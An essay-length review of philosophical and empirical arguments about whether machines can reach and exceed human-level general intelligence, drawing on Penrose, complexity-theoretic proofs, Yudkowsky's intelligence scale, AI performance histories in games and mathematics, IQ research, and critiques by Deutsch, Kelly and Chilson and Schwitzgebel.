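Roger Penrose objects that mathematical understanding is not computation, and he argues for this from Gödel's theorem. For any computer program that proves statements of arithmetic and never contradicts itself, Gödel's method produces a statement that is true exactly when the program never proves it. If the program proved the statement, the statement would be false and the program would be unreliable, so the program never proves it and it is true. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that the statement is true and therefore cannot be equivalent to any such program.

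Penrose's argument is weakest where it requires the mathematician to know that the program never contradicts itself. If human reasoning follows a program, that program is enormous and nobody has read it, and people often contradict themselves. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that nobody had proved that human minds are free of the limits that apply to machines. Even if Penrose were right about mathematicians, a machine could match an educated adult at nearly everything without the kind of insight he attributes to them.

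Chalmers answers Hubert Dreyfus's objection much as he answers Penrose's. Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human thought does not consist of following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers points out that engineers can build machines that don't work that way either, such as neural networks. Most leading AI systems are now neural networks, so Dreyfus's criticism applies mainly to an approach that researchers have largely abandoned.

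Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that an AGI would need a mathematical model of the human mind, or something equivalent, and that no such model is possible. On their account, the brain is a complex system whose parts keep changing how they interact, so no fixed set of equations can describe it well enough for a computer to simulate it.

They are probably right that nobody will be able to predict exactly what a particular person will do next year, but producing behaviour of a certain kind is easier than that. A computer model can generate a year of realistic weather even though it cannot forecast the weather on a given day next year. Their objection is also weaker against AGI in general than against emulation. Language models can hold conversations, although nobody wrote down the equations of human conversation before training them.

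Other critics, including Evan Thompson and fellow philosophers of the enactive school, argue that a mind develops out of an organism's efforts to keep itself alive. Bodies may well be important for learning. A child finds out what "heavy" means by lifting things. But robots and simulated bodies could supply some of that experience, and an adult can think well with very little control over a body. After a stroke left Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed, he dictated a memoir by blinking one eye. His case makes it unlikely that reasoning depends on movement from moment to moment, but it doesn't show that a mind could develop without a working body, because he had lived in one for more than forty years before the stroke.

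A stricter view is that minds need metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps cells alive, but this is more plausible for consciousness than for intelligence. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, but he distinguishes it from intelligence, which could increase without it. Searle remarked that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulated brain might likewise fail to feel anything. A simulated calculator, however, gives real answers. Problem-solving is like calculation in this respect, so a simulated brain could do it whether or not it was conscious.

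### The claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant the substrate premise for the sake of argument. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation and that a program for it exists. They deny that anyone could find that program, or even a rough approximation to it, by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

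They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. The engineer has to find a program A, within a fixed limit on length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

$$\Pr\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here, s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s contains the behaviours that people might show in that situation. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and A has to succeed more often than that by a margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. The method also doesn't have to work every time.

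van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable, which means that the resources needed grow explosively as n increases. If a method took one nanosecond for n = 0 and twice as long for each extra bit, it would take about 37 years for 60 bits and 40 trillion years for 100.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable under standard assumptions in the field. The input is a set of sampled binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which is true.

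Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run it several times, and test the best resulting program on new samples. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, there is almost certainly none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

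The existence of people does not directly refute this, because a human brain shows that a human-like program exists, which van Rooij and colleagues already accept. A safe can have a combination that opens it even if nobody could find that combination in a lifetime. Evolution did find the human brain, but this may have been luck, and it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. Evolution also did not work by learning from a record of human behaviour.

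The conclusion van Rooij and colleagues reach is hard to reconcile with language models, which predict new human text far better than chance. They reply that AI systems look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously, and that the systems' errors in complex situations must be vast. But Dr Ingenia's program only has to do a little better than chance, so finding many errors in an AI system is not enough to show that it falls below this standard.

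Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the mistake in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues is in how it treats the data. They introduce AI-by-Learning with data that pair situations with human behaviours, but their proof requires the learning method to handle data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on the artificial strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the proof would not reach its contradiction.

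He shows the problem by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The same mathematics would then seem to prove that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet researchers trained a successful classifier on them in 2012. A similar substitution would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey.

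According to Guerzhoy, the proof does establish that every practical learning method fails on some data, just as every prediction program fails on some string of digits. Computer scientists have known about such limits for decades. Human behaviour is much more orderly than arbitrary data. Someone's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A learning method can use this order if it has suitable inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some patterns over others.

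van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could work out the rule from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such calculations. If the data include the written steps, the rule becomes easier to learn, and programs for the algorithms that people actually use probably exist already. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

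Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof, and it makes the human example relevant again. Children learn to talk and behave like the people around them in a couple of decades, from a small sample of what people do. A system with the right inductive biases can therefore learn human behaviour. Children inherit these biases from evolution, while engineers have to find ones that work as well. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find them, but nobody has proved that they can't.

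## Whether ability extends beyond the human range

Conclusion B requires that intelligence can exceed that of the most capable people. Several writers have examined this by asking how much of the whole scale of intelligence humans cover. The most capable people are probably far from the top if the least able adults and Albert Einstein are close together on a very long scale, but they might be near it if humans span most of the scale.

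### Yudkowsky's long scale

The best-known version of the long scale comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. It places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left of a line that continues far to the right. In everyday life, by contrast, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot at one end to Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky puts the two humans so close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". Their brains differ far more in design from a chimpanzee's than from each other's.

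Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be way off on the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he associated that end of the line with planet-sized computers from science fiction. He admits that this is generalising from fictional evidence. Conclusion B depends on that part of the drawing, but the closeness of the two humans doesn't show that the line extends that far, since it could end just beyond them.

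Yudkowsky gives some evidence that people are far from the limit of intelligence. Human brains have trillions of synapses, yet most people have to concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, and nobody comes close. The multiplication example is sound, though it concerns one narrow skill. The insight calculation is less convincing because it leaves out the months of reading and failed attempts that usually come before those five minutes.

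### What the scale measures

In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests are still widely used, asked whether the seemingly enormous differences between people are real. He took the 2nd and the 999th person in each thousand, which leaves out the most extreme person at either end, and divided the higher measurement by the lower. William Stephenson's review of the book lists some of the ratios Wechsler got from about ninety sets of data: 1.04 for body temperature, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.30 for IQ, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a hard learning task. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they think.

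Stephenson objected that the result depends on the units. On an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 students a year, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight, and he thought a longer test would have produced a higher ratio. The IQ ratio also depends on the scale, because IQ has no true zero. On the modern scale, Wechsler's two people would score about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If test makers had set the average at 1,000 and kept the standard deviation at 15, the same two people, with the same intelligence, would score 957 and 1,043, a ratio of 1.09.

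Differences between people look much larger in what they produce. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites the physicist William Shockley, who found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. All of these people had enough skill to enter the field, so the range among all adults must be even wider. AI Impacts adds that training and non-cognitive skills may explain some of these gaps.

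Modest differences in ability can produce large differences in output. Shockley suggested that publishing a paper takes several qualities, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and persevering until the paper is finished, and that these multiply. Someone who was 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of eight such qualities would publish about 25 times as much (1.5^8). Wechsler likewise thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than other superior people, but that the difference has vast effects. His small ratios are therefore compatible with the large differences that AI Impacts reports.

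If the scale measures brain design, people are as close together as Yudkowsky says. But similar designs can perform very differently, as with Grace's rocket cars. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of brain-dead people, whose brains often have much the same architecture as anyone else's.

Scott Alexander tries to reconcile these measures in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He had found Yudkowsky's drawing convincing, but it seemed to conflict with how slowly machines had improved. One of his explanations is that humans are so far ahead of other animals that human ability can still vary widely. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every human is well ahead of the chimpanzee, but the gap between the village idiot and Einstein, the two humans in Yudkowsky's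 drawing, is five times the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot.

Alexander made up those numbers, and real measurements don't settle the matter. He looks at the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size predicted from its body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is bigger as a difference (5 points against 2). Nobody knows which comparison, if either, corresponds to intelligence.

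Even if human intelligence varies widely, much higher intelligence could still be possible. Alexander compares human intelligence to the size of whales. Two kinds of blue whale can differ in size by more than an elephant differs from a bacterium, because once a body that could grow very large had evolved, further growth came quickly. If brains are similar, our ancestors' intelligence increased greatly in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works. He mentions Hsu's estimate of a hundred standard deviations to show how much further intelligence might increase, but that estimate is not credible, for the reasons given earlier.

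### How long machines took to cross the human range

The history of AI gives more direct evidence than human brains do of how much engineering effort it takes to get from one level of ability to another, at least for particular tasks. Differences in ability between people can't measure that effort, because harmful mutations would make people differ whether or not better brains were hard to design.

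Chess has the longest record. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a 1957 program at about 800, the level of a beginner, and the program Rybka at 2902 in 2006, when the highest human rating on record was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human rating. The starting date comes from a diagram by Hans Moravec, who seems to have given no source for it. The end date is 2006 rather than 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall.

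Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were better than beginners by 1987, and dates superhuman play to 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Programs spent most of that time in the lower part of the range. As of September 2015, none had beaten a professional in an even game, but by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

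In the ImageNet contest, where a program could make five guesses at what each photograph showed, programs took three years to go from passing untrained people to passing a trained one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the untrained level by having five people try the task. Their error rates ranged from 11 to 26 per cent, with a median of 19. The trained level was the score of one annotator, who practised on hundreds of images and then got 5.1 per cent of 1,500 others wrong. A program passed the untrained median in 2012, with 15.3 per cent errors, and another passed the annotator in 2015, with 4.5 per cent. Because so few people took part, the true human range may be wider, and a more talented annotator might have stayed ahead of programs for longer.

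AI has crossed the human range faster in more recent cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, did better than about 11 per cent of competitors on the programming site Codeforces, by the company's own estimate. Its o3 model, announced that December, did better than 99.8 per cent. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven.

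| Task | Low human level | Top human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1952 | 1994 | About 40 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Contest programming | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months |

The starting points aren't equivalent, because the one for draughts is a respectable amateur and the one for programming is a weak competitor on a site that most people could not use.

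In mathematics, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though people had to translate the problems into a formal language and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, systems from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Five school students beat them with perfect scores. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reported that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

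The two FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems between the two tests and reduced the set from 50 to 43. OpenAI also paid for the original benchmark and has had access to many of its problems. Even so, Astra's score is very strong evidence of ability at or above the top of the human range. The problems come from many branches of research mathematics, and few mathematicians, if any, could solve most of them unaided.

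Chess may have taken so long partly because of the way early programs searched for moves. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that they looked through sequences of moves, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so a program that examined every sequence would need 35 times the computing power to look one move further. A computer that doubled in speed every two years would take about ten years to provide that. Real programs skipped most sequences and improved faster, but they still needed far more speed to look each extra move ahead.

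Alexander also suggests that human brains are very badly suited to chess, which could explain why players vary so much and why the worst of them play almost as badly as possible. He imagines a girl whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it manages a couple of operations a second. A person learning chess may likewise be using a tiny part of the brain's capacity in a roundabout way, while a champion has found a way to use more of it.

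Years are also a poor measure of effort. A few small groups worked on chess programs in the 1960s, whereas today's AI companies employ thousands of researchers and spend billions on computing. Sixteen months of work on language models may have cost more than all the work on chess. Those models also learned from people's published solutions, which could have helped them reach the human range faster than they can improve beyond it.

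In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded on social media that he had underestimated how long machines would take to get from the village idiot's level of intelligence to Einstein's. He added that the time was still less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. He didn't withdraw his claim about how far intelligence could extend beyond Einstein's.

Chess supports that claim for one task. Programs' progress didn't slow when they passed the best humans, which is unsurprising because the rules of chess have nothing to do with the limits of human players. Programs gained about 43 rating points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year between 2006 and 2020, when AI Impacts recorded a best rating of 3558. A program at that level should take about 98 per cent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, although the comparison is rough because computers mostly earn their ratings against other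 computers.

### Whether more ability keeps paying off

Ability above the human range could exist but be of little use. Many people believe something similar about IQ. According to the threshold hypothesis, a higher IQ helps people achieve more only up to a certain level, often put at 120. Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, calls this apparently false.

His main evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and planned to follow its participants for 50 years. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* reports that the study covers more than 5,000 people in five groups. Researchers selected four of the groups at around the age of twelve or thirteen using the SAT, a university entrance test for students several years older. Nearly all of these children would have got close to full marks on an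 ordinary school test, so it could not have told them apart.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, took more than 2,300 people who had scored in the top 1 per cent at age 13 and divided them into four equal groups by score. More than 25 years later, people in the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific publication or an income in the top 5 per cent. Even the lowest quarter had done far better than the general population. Similar differences between the quarters remained after researchers controlled for people's level of education and the universities they had attended.

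Vanderbilt University (2014) reported on 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Forty-four per cent had doctorates at age 38, compared with about 2 per cent of the general population, and 15 per cent had at least one patent, compared with 1 per cent. Lubinski and Benbow report that in a similar group of 259 people whom Duke University followed, 37 per cent had doctorates and 9 per cent had patents.

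These studies are observational, so other advantages could explain part of the results. A reader of Stewart-Williams's post passed on the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95 per cent of the participants in one study had used some form of academic acceleration, such as taking advanced courses early. This makes the comparison with the general population less informative. It affects the comparison within the top 1 per cent only if the most able children also got more help, which is plausible. Lubinski and Benbow themselves think enough of this help makes exceptional careers more likely.

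François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that circumstances limit what intelligence can achieve. If solving problems depended mainly on brainpower, he reasoned, people with extraordinary IQs would lead extraordinary lives and solve problems thought impossible, but most do not. Richard Feynman reportedly scored 126 on an IQ test, about the same as many undistinguished scientists. Chollet thinks that most human ability is stored outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and that a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago could have done little with their intelligence.

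The study's figures give Chollet's argument some support. Of the 320 people in the group, 85 per cent had no patent by the age of 38, and more than half had no doctorate. Ability raises the chance of exceptional achievement, but opportunity and interests also make a great deal of difference. Chollet's examples of a few great scientists with moderately high scores don't show that extra ability stops helping at the top. Higher scores could still improve everyone's chances, just as height helps in basketball even though some successful players are short.

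Chollet's argument is stronger against the idea that a very intelligent machine could quickly transform the world on its own. Such a machine would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to be built. Conclusion B, which he does not rule out, is about how well a machine could learn and perform. The study shows that greater ability continues to bring greater achievement up to the top 1 in 10,000, but researchers have no comparable data from beyond the human range.

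### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more fundamental reason to think that nothing could be much more intelligent than people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that anyone could explain. On this view, machines could think faster and remember more than people, but could not understand anything that people could never understand.

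Deutsch compares this to number systems. A tally is impractical for writing a million, and Roman numerals run out of convenient symbols. Ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number, so no other system could write whole numbers that this one can't. He thinks human thought made a similar jump when people became able to invent and criticise explanations, and that there is no higher level to reach.

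Deutsch then considers an explanation that seems beyond us. If it is too long or takes too many steps, the obstacle is memory or speed, and people can use paper and computers to get more of both. He thinks anyone who claims it would remain beyond us even with unlimited time and memory is giving up on the idea that the world is explicable, much as believers in the supernatural do.

Deutsch's claim about humans challenges only conclusion B. He accepts conclusion A because, like Turing, he thinks a suitably programmed computer could do whatever a brain does. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he wrote that AI researchers had made almost no progress towards AGI because nobody understood how people create explanations.

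The analogy with number systems is weaker than it looks, because anyone who knows the rules can write down a given number, but no known procedure leads reliably to a good explanation. A person can follow any explanation one step at a time but may never think of it. Similarly, being able to run a program doesn't mean being able to find it, which also limits the Turing machine standard for general intelligence.

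Suppose a theory combines five ideas in a particular order, and a scientist could choose each idea from 1,000 possibilities, giving 10^15 combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take about 32 million years. A second scientist with better judgement can narrow each choice to ten possibilities that include the right one. That leaves 100,000 combinations, which take about 28 hours to test at the same speed. The second scientist's advantage comes from making much better guesses, without working faster or remembering more. Deutsch could answer that good judgement is a kind of knowledge, which the first scientist could acquire. It may be, but his argument doesn't show that a person could acquire it within a lifetime.

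Computers have already produced results that no one can follow in full. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to solve a problem about colouring whole numbers, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. A person reading 1,500 characters a minute without stopping would need about 250,000 years to read it. Deutsch would probably reply that the proof is a calculation that explains very little, and that people understand the program that checked it. That is a fair answer for this proof, but it wouldn't help people follow an explanation of a disease that was equally long.

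People also can't get all the benefits of a larger memory from a notebook. Most can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once, which gives six pairs to compare, whereas ten items would give 45. A notebook can store all ten, but the reader still has to have the right two in mind together before noticing a connection between them.

Deutsch may be right that nothing explicable is permanently beyond human understanding, since nobody has produced a counterexample. But one would be hard to recognise, because a problem that people can't solve looks the same as one that they haven't solved yet. Even if he is right, a machine that found in a day an explanation that would have taken humanity a thousand years would outperform people by any ordinary standard, although people could understand the explanation afterwards.

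### Whether intelligence fits on one scale

Yudkowsky's drawing, Alexander's Zoological IQ and the idea of a human range all place minds on a single line. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejected this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Kelly expected AI to produce many new kinds of thinking, each good at some things and poor at others, because no design can be best at everything.

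Made-up scores can illustrate the point about dimensions. A squirrel might score 9 for remembering places and 1 for reasoning, and a person 3 and 8. If both abilities count equally, the person wins by 11 to 10. If memory counts double, the squirrel wins by 19 to 14. Nothing about squirrels or people determines the right weights. But a machine that scored 10 for both would beat them whatever the weights were. Kelly's argument therefore shows that some comparisons have no answer, but it leaves open whether a machine could be better than people at nearly everything, which is how superintelligence is usually defined.

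Kelly could still be right that trade-offs prevent any one machine from doing this. Such trade-offs do constrain a single brain, which has a fixed amount of tissue and energy, but a machine can be larger, and it can switch between specialised programs as a person switches between tools.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop a more careful version of the objection. Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's informal one, but they argue that no single number can measure it without arbitrary choices. They call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses go together as they do in people, and "strange" if they don't. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman ability at some tasks and less ability than people at others. Even within one subject, it may combine brilliant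 insights with mistakes that hardly any human would make.

A ridiculous mistake on a test is good evidence that a person lacks ability, because people who can do hard things in a subject can nearly always do the easy ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the same inference fails for machines. High scores can mislead too, as GPT-5's uneven results on Hendrycks and colleagues' test showed. The g factor makes a single scale a reasonable summary of human ability, but the scale may not work for minds with a different origin.

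Even within the human range, a single number does not fully describe a person's ability. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, by Robertson, Smeets, Lubinski and Benbow, concludes that a gifted teenager's level of ability predicts how much they will achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts in which field. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants who took tests of spatial ability as well as mathematical and verbal ones. Of these, 160 had published academic work or obtained a patent by the age of 48. Mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in the kind of work they produced, and spatial scores accounted for another 7.5 per cent.

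Strange intelligence could also explain the long crossing times. Alexander considered whether machines spend years in the human range because they are far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others. He thought this happened too often to be a coincidence. But another of his readers suggested that researchers may be most interested in comparing people and machines at a task while both are competitive at it, which is no longer the case for tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

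### Current AI compared with people

GPT-6 Astra is a good example of strange intelligence. A person who could solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 would almost certainly be good at working out the rules of a simple new game. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that humans solve all of the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation scored Astra at 62.7 per cent on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

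On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which had features that OpenAI designed to help the model manage its context, the information available to it at each step. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models. Which score better represents Astra's ability depends on whether such features count as part of the machine or as help from its engineers. People get credit for puzzles they solve with a notebook, but they also decide for themselves what to write down. The gap suggests that Astra's difficulty on the standard harness was largely in keeping track of what it had already learned.

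At least two people solved each task in the previous version of the test, but the average participant solved only about 60 per cent. A human score of 100 per cent can therefore mean that people solved every task between them, not that a typical person did. Astra's weakness on the test is still a reason not to treat its success in mathematics as proof of general superiority. That weakness may not last long, since the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was only 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026.

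Physical tasks remain harder for machines. AI Impacts surveyed the field and placed robots in the fumbling and slow part of the human range on some tasks. It found nobody who expected them to reach normal human ability soon. Progress since then has been uneven. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, entrants had to make a simulated robot do 50 household jobs, such as tidying up and preparing food. The winning system scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished jobs, but people operating the same robot by remote control had completed all 50 to provide training examples.

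AI has done better at driving. In 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars were stuck somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Their cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo did the analysis itself and compared its cars with average drivers, not the best ones.

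How much these weaknesses matter depends on what counts as a cognitive task. If loading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen counts, today's AI has not yet matched an educated adult. If only problems someone could solve at a desk count, the remaining gaps are mostly in learning from experience and staying reliable over long tasks. Neither kind of gap is evidence of a limit at the human level, because people already do these things, so it is possible for a physical system to do them. But a machine's strength in mathematics doesn't guarantee that the same methods will close these gaps.
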